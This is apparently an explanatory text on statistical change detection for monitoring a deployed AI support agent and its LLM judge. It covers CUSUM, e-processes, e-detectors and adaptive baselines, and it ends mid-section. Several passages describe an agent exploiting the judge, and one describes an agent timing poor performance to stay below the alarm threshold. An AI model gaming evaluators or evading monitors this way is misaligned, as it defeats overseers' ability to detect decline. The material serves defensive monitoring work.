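If experts reassess 35 of the 350 conversations that people grade each week, and the differences between the experts' grades and the original ones have a standard deviation of 10 points, the last term has a standard error of 1.7 points. This raises the standard error of the weekly estimate from 0.6 to 1.8 points, so the smallest fall the company can detect now depends mainly on the number of expert assessments rather than the number of ordinary grades.

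## Setting an alarm threshold for continuous monitoring

Each morning the support company can compute estimates of the gap and of quality, each with a standard error. It then has to decide how large a change should raise an alarm. The usual rules for a single comparison fail because the company repeats the comparison every day.

### False alarms from repeated looking

Suppose the company tests each day's grades at the 5% level, so the test has a 5% chance of raising an alarm on a day when nothing is wrong. The chance of no alarm in 30 independent days like this is $0.95^{30} = 0.21$, so the company has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in the first month.

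Testing the average of all grades so far only slows the accumulation of false alarms, because successive tests share most of their data. A company that keeps testing will eventually get a false alarm. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, trace warnings about this problem to 1940, when the mathematician William Feller noticed it in studies of extrasensory perception. The statistician Francis Anscombe later called it "sampling to a foregone conclusion". The warnings had limited effect. In an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking if their results were significant.

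Teams that monitor language models commonly repeat a test at a fixed significance level after every new score, according to *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026). Li had a judge model repeatedly re-score items from a fixed set that people had already graded. After each score, a test at the 5% level compared the recent gap between judge and humans with its starting value. Although the judge never changed, the test raised an alarm in 75% of the runs on assistant answers and 67% of those on summaries. When Li changed the judge partway through, the alarm came before the change in 16 of 60 runs on assistant answers.

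One remedy is to divide the 5% among all the tests. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, consider a schedule that gives test $i$ a share of $6/(\pi^2 i^2)$, because these shares add up to one over an unlimited number of tests. The threshold then rises from about 1.9 standard errors on day 1 to 4.0 on day 30. This controls false alarms, but it ignores the overlap between successive tests, so the threshold is higher than necessary.

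### Average run length and detection delay

A monitor that runs for years will probably raise a false alarm, so the practical question is how often it does so. The *average run length* is the expected time to a false alarm when nothing has changed. The *detection delay* is the time between the start of a change and the alarm.

A daily test at the 5% level has an average run length of 20 days. If the company waits for a value three standard errors above normal, the daily chance of a false alarm falls to 0.135% and the run length rises to 741 days, but real problems also take longer to detect. Statisticians therefore fix the run length and look for the rule with the shortest delay. Delay depends on when the change happens and on the data just before it, so they usually compare the rules' worst-case delays.

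The right run length depends on how much harm a false alarm does, how much harm a day's delay does, and how many statistics the company monitors. Ten independent charts, each with a run length of 1,000 days, will together produce a false alarm about every 100 days.

### Control charts and CUSUM

The engineer Walter Shewhart introduced control charts for factories in the 1920s. A basic chart raises an alarm when a sample's value crosses a fixed limit, often three standard errors from normal. The support company's daily gap has a standard error of 1.41, so a limit of three standard errors is 4.24 points above the starting gap. The expected gap widens by 0.15 points a day and reaches that limit just after day 28.

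This rule is slow because it judges each day separately. Ten consecutive days at two standard errors above normal would raise no alarm, although such a run would almost never happen by chance. The CUSUM chart, short for cumulative sum, adds these smaller excesses together. The British statistician E. S. Page proposed it in 1954. With $x_t$ for today's gap and $r$ for the reference, meaning the normal gap, the chart computes

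$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - r - k)$$

and raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds $h$. The allowance $k$ is subtracted every day, so ordinary fluctuations pull the sum back towards zero. The maximum stops the sum from going negative, since otherwise a long good period would build up credit that could hide a later problem.

Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives the standard rule for $k$, which is half the shift that the chart should detect fastest. If the company wants to catch a shift of one standard error, $k$ is about 0.7. The threshold $h$ then determines the average run length, and five standard errors, or 7.05, is a common choice. The reference here is the starting gap of zero. (A baseline that moves for legitimate reasons needs different treatment.) On the expected path, the chart develops as follows:

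| Day | Expected gap | Gap minus $k$ | $S_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1.50 | 0.80 | 2.55 |
| 12 | 1.80 | 1.10 | 4.60 |
| 13 | 1.95 | 1.25 | 5.85 |
| 14 | 2.10 | 1.40 | 7.25 |

CUSUM raises an alarm on day 14, when the gap is only 1.5 standard errors above normal, about two weeks before the single-day rule.

This illustration leaves out random noise, which narrows the difference. A single unusually high day can trigger the three-standard-error rule early, and by day 18 that rule is more likely than not to have raised an alarm. Noise also tends to bring CUSUM's alarm forward slightly, because the maximum discards some downward fluctuations. CUSUM should still be faster, but by less than two weeks. It does not raise more false alarms in exchange. For independent normal noise, a standard approximation gives CUSUM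 an average run length of about 900 days before a false alarm, compared with 741 for the three-standard-error rule.

A widening gap can accompany real improvement, so the company should also chart quality itself. The combined estimate from human grades and judge scores has a standard error of 1.5, which suggests $k = 0.75$ and $h = 7.5$. Quality falls by only 0.05 points a day, so on the expected path this second chart raises an alarm on day 32. For more than two weeks before then, the company would know that the judge had become less reliable without having clear evidence that service was worse.

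In its general form, CUSUM adds $\log\,(f_1(x)/f_0(x))$ to its sum for each new value $x$, where $f_0$ is the distribution of values before the change and $f_1$ is the distribution afterwards. This term is positive when $x$ is more likely under $f_1$ than under $f_0$. For normal data in units of standard errors and a shift of $\delta$, it equals $\delta(x - \delta/2)$, which is why $k$ is half the shift. Wang and Xie (2022) report in *Sequential change-point detection* that no rule with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM, provided that both distributions are known exactly.

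The support company doesn't know the normal gap or its standard deviation exactly, and small errors in either matter. Suppose some days are worse than others for everyone, perhaps because of an outage, and the true standard deviation of the daily gap is 2.0 instead of 1.41. CUSUM's average run length would then drop from about 900 days to about 90. Setting the reference 0.45 points too low would have roughly the same effect, and an error of that size is quite likely if the company estimates the normal gap from ten days of data.

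### Confidence sequences and e-processes

Newer methods guarantee a limit on false alarms even when the exact distribution is unknown. One of their basic tools is the *confidence sequence*. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value if the company computes it once, on a date chosen in advance. A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval for every day, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The company can therefore check the results as often as it likes and stop at any time.

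Continuous monitoring requires wider intervals. If the gap were steady, 30 days of data would be enough to estimate it to within 0.5 points with an ordinary interval, and to within about 0.8 points with a standard confidence sequence tuned for a month of data.

The other tool is the *e-process*, which is easiest to understand as a bet. Suppose the support agent normally fails to solve 20% of customers' problems. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that failures have become more common. Each graded failure multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5, and each success multiplies it by 0.875. If the failure rate is still 20%, the average multiplier is

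$$0.2 \times 1.5 + 0.8 \times 0.875 = 1,$$

so the gambler can't expect to profit. A result called Ville's inequality then says that the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The company can check the gambler's money after every grade and raise an alarm at 20 units, and its chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

If failures rise to 30%, the money grows by about 2.9% per grade. It typically reaches 20 units after about 106 grades, a little over two days' work for the graders. The gambler's money is an example of an e-process, a running score that is never negative and whose expected value, when nothing has changed, is at most 1 no matter when the company stops. The gambler may change the bet size along the way, but each bet can depend only on earlier grades.

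Li compared an e-process with the repeated 5% test and with Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, on the same judge scores. The change to detect was a real Gemini model update, which raised most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | False alarms, answers | False alarms, summaries | Change detected, answers | Change detected, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated 5% test | 75% | 67% | 73% | – |
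| Page–Hinkley | 8% | 3% | 8% | 40% |
| E-process | 3% | 3% | 97% | 83% |

On assistant answers, Page–Hinkley detected the update no more often than it raised false alarms. Its settings may have suited larger changes, so the result doesn't show that all CUSUM-type charts would do so badly. The two methods differ more clearly in setup, because Li needed 60 runs without any change to calibrate Page–Hinkley's threshold, while the e-process needed none. The e-process wasn't especially quick, though, with a median delay on assistant answers of 498 items, or about 100 re-scored ones.

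### Harmful and harmless shifts

A reliable alarm is still a nuisance if it goes off for changes that don't matter. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists many things that can drift after deployment, including users' prompts, the documents a model retrieves, its tools and its refusal policy. If customers of the support company started asking about a new product, for example, a test for any change in the data would eventually raise an alarm, even if the agent handled their questions well.

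Podkopaev and Ramdas instead test for a fall in performance larger than a tolerance the user chooses, so that real but small changes can be ignored. Their alarm rule compares an upper bound on the error rate before deployment with a lower bound, taken from a confidence sequence, on the error rate since then. If each bound has a 2.5% error probability, the chance of ever raising an alarm when the increase in the error rate has stayed within the tolerance is at most 5%. Zhang and colleagues later added model-generated labels to this rule.

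The researchers tried this on a network trained to recognise handwritten digits. They blurred some images, drew zigzags over others and shifted or distorted others with a transformation called *translate*. To a person, translated digits look the least damaged, but only translation consistently raised the error rate by more than the tolerance. In a similar test on photographs with artificial fog, only the heaviest fog consistently raised alarms. The visible change in the data was therefore a poor guide to the harm it did.

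Like Zhang and colleagues' monitor, this method is slow to detect drifting quality because it averages the error over the whole time since deployment. Podkopaev and Ramdas mention a solution from the statistician Gary Lorden (1971), which is to start a new test at every time point and raise an alarm when any test does. If each test has a false-alarm probability of at most $\delta$, the average run length is at least $1/\delta$.

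### E-detectors

A single e-process has a related problem, because the gambler loses money while nothing is wrong. After 1,000 grades at the normal failure rate, a typical gambler has about $e^{-26}$ units left. If failures then rise to 30%, the gambler needs roughly 900 more grades just to get back to 1 unit.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, solve this by sending in a new gambler, with 1 new unit, at every observation. Gamblers who arrived long before the change have lost nearly everything, but one who arrives just as it happens starts with a full unit. If $L_n$ is the multiplier from observation $n$, there are two simple ways to combine the gamblers. The *Shiryaev–Roberts* version adds up all their money,

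$$M_n = L_n\,(M_{n-1} + 1),$$

and the CUSUM version follows the richest gambler,

$$M_n = L_n \max(M_{n-1},\, 1).$$

Both start from $M_0 = 0$. With the multipliers from the earlier example, four graded conversations give:

| Grade | Multiplier | Shiryaev–Roberts | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Success | 0.875 | 2.19 | 1.31 |
| Failure | 1.5 | 4.78 | 1.97 |
| Failure | 1.5 | 8.67 | 2.95 |

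Both are *e-detectors*, meaning that when nothing has changed, their expected value at any stopping time is at most the expected number of observations so far. If the company raises an alarm when $M_n$ reaches $1/\alpha$, the average run length is at least $1/\alpha$. This is because the gamblers have brought in $n$ units after $n$ observations, and none of them can expect a profit. If the alarm requires 1,000 units, at least 1,000 observations must pass on average before a false alarm.

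The run length is measured in observations, so it has to be converted to days when choosing the threshold. At 50 grades a day, 1,000 observations take 20 days. For a run length of 1,000 days, the threshold has to be 50,000. Raising it from 1,000 to 50,000 adds about 139 grades to the delay in the example, or just under three days.

The guarantee is often conservative for the CUSUM version. For independent, normally distributed data and a target shift of one standard deviation, a threshold of 1,000 gives an actual average run length of about 6,400. A company that knows the distribution of its data under normal conditions well can therefore use a lower threshold and detect changes sooner. Otherwise, Shin and colleagues recommend Shiryaev–Roberts, because its total is never smaller than CUSUM's, so it reaches the same threshold no later.

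They demonstrated the approach on the score differences in eight seasons of Cleveland Cavaliers basketball games. These differences don't follow a convenient distribution, and their spread changes from season to season, but it is safe to assume that no team wins by more than 80 points. With only that assumption and a run length of at least 1,000 games, the method detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

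The average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, which helps when the company doesn't know how large the change will be or where it will happen. It can run one with small bets and one with large bets, or one for each type of customer, and apply a single threshold to the average. With ten e-detectors and a threshold of 1,000, the alarm is sure to trigger if any one of them reaches 10,000. For a shift of one standard deviation, reaching 10,000 instead of 1,000 takes about five more observations. Pooling all customers into one monitor can miss a problem completely. In one of Li's experiments, a pooled monitor never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, while separate monitors for each topic did, on the same grading budget.

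An average run length can conceal a high risk of early false alarms. A rule that raises a false alarm on day 1 half the time and on day 1,999 otherwise has an average run length of 1,000 days. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, shows that an e-detector with a threshold of $b$ has a probability of at most $t/b$ of raising a false alarm within the first $t$ observations. A daily e-detector with a threshold of 1,000 therefore has at most a 6% chance of a false alarm in its first 60 days. A similar bound holds if the company uses the data to decide when to stop monitoring.

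Some companies may prefer to limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Shin and colleagues do this by giving later gamblers less starting money, so that their total starting money never exceeds 1 unit. But the detection delay then grows roughly with the logarithm of how long the monitor has already been running. A fixed average run length usually makes more sense for a service with no planned end date.

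### How quickly any monitor can detect a change

No choice of threshold can make detection arbitrarily fast. For a long average run length of $1/\alpha$, Wang and Xie give the smallest achievable worst-case delay as approximately

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D(f_1 \,\|\, f_0)},$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence of the changed distribution from the normal one. This is the same quantity that measures how far tuning has moved a language model, but here it measures how much evidence of the change an average observation provides. For normal data whose mean shifts by $\delta$ standard deviations, it equals $\delta^2/2$.

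With an average run length of 1,000, $\log(1/\alpha)$ is 6.9. Detecting a shift of half a standard deviation takes about $6.9/0.125 = 55$ observations, and detecting a shift of one standard deviation takes about $6.9/0.5 = 14$. A bound from Shin and colleagues guarantees that their e-detectors, with bets chosen for the right shift, need at most about 72 and 19 observations on average for these two shifts.

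The formula is accurate only for very long run lengths. A CUSUM chart tuned to exactly the right shift, with its threshold set to give a run length of exactly 1,000, would need about 31 and 10 observations. The formula is more useful for comparing options than for predicting when a shift will be detected. In the formula, halving the shift quadruples the detection delay, while raising the run length from a thousand to a million only doubles it.

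More precise measurements also shorten the detection delay. Suppose the support agent's quality suddenly fell by three points. Human grades alone have a daily standard error of 2.8, and the formula gives a delay of about 12 days. Combining them with the judge's scores reduces the standard error to 1.5 and the delay to about three and a half days. To get the same speed-up by changing the threshold, the company would have to accept about one false alarm a week.

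Some changes are impossible to detect reliably at any speed. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (Ramdas, 2026) works out when a monitor can detect a change in independent observations while also avoiding early false alarms. Roughly, there must be a list of fixed-size tests such that, for every kind of failure, at least one test raises an alarm more often under that failure than under any normal condition. If a failing agent produces the same distribution of grades as a good one, no such test exists. Adjusting the threshold won't help in that case, and the company needs different evidence, such as refund records.

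### Monitoring without specifying what normal looks like

Most of these methods require the company to say in advance which values count as normal. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, removed that requirement in July 2026. Their method considers every possible constant mean $\theta$. For each one, it runs a Shiryaev–Roberts e-detector that accumulates evidence against the claim that the mean has been $\theta$ all along. It then takes the smallest of these totals,

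$$D_t = \inf_\theta \sum_{s=1}^{t} M^{\theta}_{s:t},$$

where $M^{\theta}_{s:t}$ is the money at time $t$ of a gambler who started at time $s$ and bet against $\theta$. The alarm goes off only when the data contradict every constant mean.

If the gap stays near 3 points for three months and then moves to 5, a constant mean of 3 does not fit the recent data, a constant mean of 5 does not fit the older data, and any value in between eventually fits neither. The company does not have to specify 3 as the reference. The method keeps the guarantees on average run length and early false alarms. For a change in the mean with a known limit on the noise, its delay approaches $\log(1/\alpha)$ divided by $\delta^2/2$, as in the classical formula.

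That delay result requires a long enough stable period before the change, because the method estimates normal behavior from the data. The support agent began to drift on day 0, so the company would have to include records from before it started tuning. The method responds to changes in either direction, so a real improvement could set it off. Someone would have to check which way quality had moved before treating the alarm as a sign of decline.

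### What the guarantees assume

All of these guarantees describe what happens while a stated *null hypothesis* is true, so its exact wording matters. One option is that the grades are independent draws from a fixed distribution. An agent under continual tuning can easily violate this without getting worse, for example if its mistakes start to come in clusters. An alarm might then correctly indicate that the hypothesis is false but be useless to the company, because quality hasn't fallen.

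A better version is *conditional on the past*, meaning that the expected failure rate on the next graded conversation is at most 20% whatever has happened so far. The conversations can depend on one another and the agent can change every day, as long as this stays true. But during an outage, several failures in a row make another failure that day more likely, so the conditional failure rate can exceed 20% even if the usual daily average hasn't changed. Betting once a day on the average of the 50 grades, rather than on each conversation, avoids this problem if outages can't be predicted from one day to the next.

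The hypothesis describes the agent's ordinary work only if a program picks the graded conversations at random after they have ended. The company can grade more conversations when it becomes suspicious. Li's monitor does this by raising the probability of an expensive check as evidence accumulates. Its limit on false alarms still holds because each probability depends only on earlier data and the calculation accounts for that probability.

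Under these conditions, false-alarm control can still hold when an agent reacts to the monitor. Shin and colleagues allow an adversary to use everything observed so far to choose when the change happens and what follows it. This doesn't affect the average run length, which depends only on what happens while quality is still acceptable.

Software may weaken the guarantee in less obvious ways. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes GLIDE, a library that monitors batches containing a few human labels and many automated ones. Its guarantee is approximate and depends on each batch having enough human labels for the batch's estimate to be roughly normally distributed. A company that grades five conversations a week could therefore get more false alarms than it planned for. The exact methods avoid this problem, but they need a known range for the grades and often take longer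 to raise an alarm.

Prompt detection needs much stronger assumptions. The delay bounds from Shin and colleagues require the data after the change to be independent of the earlier data and to keep the same statistical behaviour. An agent that reacts to the monitor can break both conditions by performing badly while the statistic is low and improving as the statistic approaches the threshold. Even if the agent doesn't react to the monitor, a gap that stays less than $k$ above the reference adds nothing to CUSUM on average, so some loss can continue for a long time without an alarm.

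## Thresholds that adapt to a changing baseline

The three-standard-error rule and CUSUM both compare today's gap with a fixed *baseline*, the record of what is normal. The normal gap can change for reasons unrelated to gaming, and a fixed baseline then produces repeated false alarms. A baseline that follows recent data avoids this, but it can also follow a slow decline in quality, so that no alarm goes off.

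### Harmless changes that set off a fixed threshold

Suppose that before any tuning, the support company's judge underrated simple conversations by 3 points and overrated complex ones by 7. With 70% simple and 30% complex conversations, the average gap was $-0.7 \times 3 + 0.3 \times 7 = 0$. The company then launches a complicated product, and complex conversations rise to 50%. The average gap becomes $-0.5 \times 3 + 0.5 \times 7 = 2$, although neither the judge nor the agent has changed. The three-standard-error rule now raises a false alarm about every 18 days instead of every 741. If the measured gap stays at its expected value, CUSUM raises a false alarm within six days.

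Mobile networks have the same difficulty because traffic varies with the time of day. *Adaptive Two-Stage Online Learning for Service-Affecting Failure Detection in Mobile Core Networks* (2026) explains that fixed limits cause false alarms in quiet hours and miss real failures at peak times. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026), CUSUM was applied to the errors of models that predict an agent's environment. Its false positive rate was above 95% even without drift, because the normal errors were not steady. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, warns customers who run AI agents that a baseline frozen at deployment "will eventually flag every day as anomalous".

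If the company knows why the gap changed, it can sometimes calculate the new baseline directly. In the example, weighting the old gaps for simple and complex conversations by the new mix gives a baseline of 2 points. This calculation uses no recent gaps, so it can't hide recent gaming. But it needs reliable estimates of the gap for each type of conversation from before tuning began, and none exist for a new type of question. Most adaptive rules therefore estimate the baseline from recent values.

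### Rolling means and quantiles

The simplest adaptive rule uses a rolling mean and standard deviation:

1. Take the gaps from the previous $W$ days, leaving out today's.
2. Compute their mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$.
3. Raise an alarm if today's gap exceeds $m + ks$, where $k$ is often 3.
4. Tomorrow, add today's gap to the window and drop the oldest one.

This works well for sudden jumps but badly for steady growth. If the gap grows by $d$ a day, today's value is above the average of the previous $W$ values by

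$$\frac{d\,(W+1)}{2}.$$

For the support agent, with $d = 0.15$ and a 30-day window, that is 2.3 points. The growth also spreads out the values inside the window, which raises $s$ from 1.4 to about 1.9 and the alarm limit to 5.8 points above the mean.

Once the whole window lies on the slope, faster growth doesn't help trigger the rule. For a straight line with slope $d$ and no noise, the standard deviation is $d\sqrt{W(W+1)/12}$, so today's value is $\sqrt{3(W+1)/W}$ standard deviations above the mean. With a 30-day window this is about 1.8, whatever the slope. A steep rise can trigger the rule while the window still contains earlier flat values, but a company that misses that warning may not get another.

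A *rolling quantile* replaces the mean and standard deviation with a ranking. The monitor sorts the last $W$ values and raises an alarm if the new one exceeds, say, the 90th percentile. The values don't have to follow a bell curve, and one extreme value barely changes the threshold. But a 90th percentile flags about 10% of values even when nothing is wrong. To get one false alarm in 741 days from the daily gap, the company would need roughly the 99.87th percentile, and estimating that takes more than two years of data.

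The Evaluator Stress Test by Akter and colleagues estimates how much of an answer's score depends on layout. They tried replacing its fixed threshold of 0.6 with the 90th percentile over a sliding window of 50 training checkpoints.

| Threshold | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.6, tuned on labelled answers | 0.717 | 0.752 | 0.734 |
| Running 90th percentile | 0.728 | 0.724 | 0.726 |

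The researchers conclude that a team could start using the test in a new domain without labelled calibration data. That would be useful, because their standard procedure requires people to label 100 samples at the start and to recalibrate every 20 checkpoints. But their language-model runs had only ten checkpoints each, so a 50-checkpoint window never filled and the rule never discarded old values. A rolling threshold can start to treat gaming as normal once it discards old values, and these runs didn't test for that.

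The reported recall of 72% is also higher than the rule could achieve with stable scores. People judged about 17% of the answers to be gamed, so a rule that flags 10% of answers can find at most 10/17, or 59%, of the gamed ones. Together with the reported precision, the recall implies that the rule flagged about 17% of answers. That can happen while layout dependence is increasing, because the older, lower values keep the threshold low. Once the scores stopped rising, the rule would go back to flagging 10% of answers however many were gamed, so the daily number of flags would not measure how common gaming was.

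### Exponentially weighted baselines

An *exponentially weighted moving average* (EWMA) gives recent values more weight than older ones and needs no stored window. With $x_t$ for today's gap and $b_t$ for the baseline, the monitor does the following each day:

1. It compares $x_t$ with yesterday's baseline, $b_{t-1}$.
2. It raises an alarm if the difference exceeds $k$ standard deviations.
3. It updates the baseline to $b_t = (1-w)\,b_{t-1} + w\,x_t$.

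The weight $w$ determines how quickly the baseline changes. With $w = 0.2$, the latest three days supply about half of it.

Suppose an update to the judge harmlessly raises every score by 5 points. A fixed limit of 4.24 points would then trigger an alarm on about 70% of days until someone changed the limit. With the moving baseline, the expected deviation is 5 points on the first day, then 4, 3.2 and 2.6 on the next three. The company can expect one or two alarms before they stop.

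The monitor can estimate the normal spread in the same way. *Efficient Zero-Shot Video Anomaly Detection via Signal-Aware Adaptive Fusion (SAAF)* (2026) selects unusual video frames by keeping moving averages of the values and their squares and setting the threshold a chosen number of standard deviations above the mean. But one extreme day can then make the monitor useless for some time. If an outage raises the support company's gap by 20 points for one day, the estimated standard deviation rises from about 1.4 to 8. A week later, the three-standard-deviation limit is still nearly 13 points.

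One solution is to leave suspicious values out of the baseline. *TrackShield* (2026), a defence for systems that track objects in video, updates its baseline only with frames whose anomaly score is below the alarm threshold. This keeps out obvious anomalies, but the baseline can't adjust after a large harmless change, because the new normal values all score above the threshold. The baseline also still absorbs any decline slow enough to keep scores below the threshold.

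### How a moving baseline absorbs slow decline

The effect of a slow decline on an EWMA is easy to calculate. Let $e_t = x_t - b_{t-1}$ be today's deviation from the baseline. If the gap grows by $d$ each day, then tomorrow's deviation is

$$e_{t+1} = (x_t + d) - (b_{t-1} + w\,e_t) = (1-w)\,e_t + d .$$

The deviation stops changing when $e = (1-w)e + d$, which gives

$$e = \frac{d}{w}.$$

The baseline then rises as fast as the gap and stays a constant distance behind it. In the support example, $d = 0.15$ and $w = 0.2$, so the deviation settles at 0.75 points, about half the daily standard error of 1.41. A three-standard-error rule raises an alarm on about 0.7% of days. Over 60 days, the company has about a one in three chance of getting any alarm, even though the gap reaches 9 points.

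This calculation ignores noise in the baseline, which makes the deviation's standard deviation about 5% larger. If the limit stayed at 4.24 points, the slow decline would still usually go unnoticed, with alarms on about 1% of days instead of 0.7%. False alarms on a steady gap would rise from 0.135% to 0.22% of days.

A smaller weight makes the decline visible but also slows the adjustment to harmless changes:

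| Weight $w$ | Deviation settles at | Expected deviation passes 4.24 points | Time to absorb 90% of a harmless jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.75 points | Never | 11 days |
| 0.05 | 3 points | Never | 45 days |
| 0.02 | 7.5 points | Day 42 | 114 days |
| 0.01 | 15 points | Day 34 | 230 days |
| 0 (fixed baseline) | Keeps growing | Day 29 | Never |

No weight solves both problems, because the rule uses only the sequence of gaps. A rise of 0.15 points a day looks the same whether customers' questions are gradually changing or the agent is learning to exploit the judge.

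AWS recommends updating the baseline with weekly windows for agents under active development and with monthly or longer windows for stable ones. Weekly windows suit agents whose normal behaviour changes often, but an agent that a company is still tuning against a judge is also the most likely to drift towards exploits. The support agent's deviation would settle at 0.6 points with a seven-day rolling mean, compared with 2.3 points with a 30-day one.

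Experiments show the same effect. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) monitored agents whose tool use gradually drifted from its starting pattern. An anomaly score based on a rolling history peaked at 0.388, then fell to 0.270 as the drifted behaviour filled the history. In a study of radio monitoring, *When Does Spatial Cooperation Help?* (2026), an unauthorised transmitter stayed on for 800 samples but stopped triggering the alarm after about 150. Freezing the background estimate during suspected interference left the estimate out of date as the real background drifted. Predicting the drift during the freeze improved recovery, but interference that grew gradually stayed below the limits in every run and became part of the background estimate.

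### A monitor that adapts twice

Shukla (2025), in *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems*, combines several adaptive rules in a system for monitoring AI agents, Adaptive Multi-Dimensional Monitoring. At each step, it does the following:

1. It subtracts each metric's rolling mean and divides by the rolling standard deviation, using a window of 80 steps. The result is the metric's *z-score*.
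2. It combines the z-scores into five scores, covering capability, robustness, safety, interaction with people and economic impact.
3. It updates an EWMA of each score with a weight of 0.25 and raises an alarm if a score is too far from its average.
4. It computes the Mahalanobis distance of all five scores from their usual values. It raises an alarm if the squared distance exceeds 15.1, which should happen in about 1% of normal steps.

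The last step can detect unusual combinations, such as a jump in efficiency together with a fall in safety. Shukla tested the system on simulated workflows in which agents began to depart from their instructions, and averaged the results over ten runs:

| Method | Time to detect simulated goal drift | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds | 12.3 seconds | 4.5% |
| EWMA only | 9.8 seconds | 2.8% |
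| Mahalanobis distance only | 10.1 seconds | 3.1% |
| Combined system | 5.6 seconds | 0.9% |

The paper also describes 8,400 events from a real workplace assistant, in which two people labelled the anomalies, but reports no separate results for them. All the figures in the table come from simulation. Some figures are also inconsistent. The text gives the time saved over fixed thresholds as 2.3 to 3.9 seconds across all types of anomaly, but the table shows 6.7 seconds for goal drift.

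The design is also poorly suited to noticing a decline over two months, which is a very different task from detection within seconds. When a metric changes at a constant rate, its z-score settles at a constant value, because the rolling mean stays a fixed distance behind. The EWMA in step 3 then converges to that value. For the support company's gap, the z-score would settle at about 1.6 once the window was full, and the EWMA would remove even that small signal as the deviation from it shrank to zero.

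False alarms would also be a problem. If the joint test ran once for each of the 8,400 events, a 1% false alarm rate would produce about 84 false alarms in two weeks, or six a day.

### Rules that reset after a detected change

Other methods keep their reference until the data provide evidence of a change. In the Drift Detection Method, which Gama, Medas and colleagues introduced in *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004), the reference is the best error rate so far. The original purpose was to decide when to retrain a prediction model. Applied to the support agent's failures, it works like this:

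1. After grade $i$, compute the share of failures so far, $p_i$, and its standard error, $s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)/i}$.
2. If $p_i + s_i$ is the lowest value so far, store the pair as $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$.
3. Once there are more than 30 grades, issue a warning if $p_i + s_i \ge p_{\min} + 2s_{\min}$.
4. Declare a change if $p_i + s_i \ge p_{\min} + 3s_{\min}$.
5. After a declared change, train a new model on the data since the warning and start the record again. If the error falls back below the warning level first, treat the warning as a false alarm.

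Suppose the agent fails 20% of the time over 400 grades, so $s_{\min} = 0.02$. The warning level is then 0.24 and the change level is 0.26. If failures rise to 30%, the expected path reaches the warning level after about 110 more grades and the change level after about 315, which is just over six days of grading. If the stable period had lasted 4,000 grades instead of 400, it would take about 590 more grades to declare a change, because $p_i$ averages over the whole history.

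The stored minimum doesn't rise until the method declares a change, so a slow decline can't gradually become the baseline. Gama and colleagues tested the method on eight artificial datasets with three kinds of model. On one dataset with a sudden change, a neural network's final error was 1.9% with the method and 48.9% without it. On the dataset with gradual change, the method cut a decision tree's error from 20.5% to 10.9%, but the neural network's only from 23.3% to 22.5%. In a test on Australian electricity prices, training only on the data the method selected cut the error in predicting the last day from 18.7% to 10.4%.

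These results measure how well a model recovers after retraining, so they provide little evidence about detection delay. The evidence on false alarms is also limited. The method raised none on a census dataset that the researchers expected to be stable, but it repeatedly applies limits of two and three standard errors without guaranteeing an average run length.

The reset in step 5 makes sense for a prediction model, because retraining on correct labels can fix the errors. If the support company restarted the record without fixing the agent, a 30% failure rate would become the new baseline.

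Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, remove the need to choose a window length. Their method, ADWIN, lets the window grow while the data look stable and shortens it when they don't. For values between 0 and 1, it does the following after each new observation:

1. It adds the observation to the window, which now holds $n$ values.
2. It considers every way of splitting the window into an older part with $n_0$ values and a newer part with $n_1$.
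3. It compares the difference between the two means with

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{m}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}} + \frac{2}{3m}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}, \qquad m = \frac{n_0 n_1}{n_0+n_1},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the window and $\delta$ sets the tolerance for false alarms.

4. If the difference exceeds $\epsilon$ for any split, it drops the oldest data and checks again.

Suppose the window holds 1,000 graded conversations, with a 20% failure rate in the older half and 30% in the newer half. With $\delta = 0.01$, $\epsilon$ is about 0.17, so the difference of 0.10 is too small and ADWIN keeps the whole window. To detect this difference, ADWIN would need about 1,320 grades in each half, or about 700 new grades if the window already held 10,000 stable ones. The e-process in the previous section typically needed only 106, but the company had to supply the normal failure rate of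 20%.

ADWIN eventually detects a slow decline because it keeps old data in the window until they clearly differ from the new data, but detection can take a long time. On the 50 daily differences between judge and human scores, with $\delta = 0.01$ and a window that starts on day 0, the expected path reaches the first cut only near the end of the 60 days.

Bifet and Gavaldà prove bounds on both false positives and false negatives. The false positive bound applies to each step, so $\delta = 0.01$ guarantees only that each check has at most a 1% chance of a false cut. At 50 grades a day, that allows an average of one false cut every two days. The inequalities behind $\epsilon$ are conservative, so false cuts should be much rarer in practice, but the formal guarantee is weaker than an e-detector's.

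Each cut also discards the evidence of the earlier baseline. A company using ADWIN to monitor quality should record the mean before and after each cut, and treat the cut as a reason to investigate.

### Wider tolerances for smaller samples

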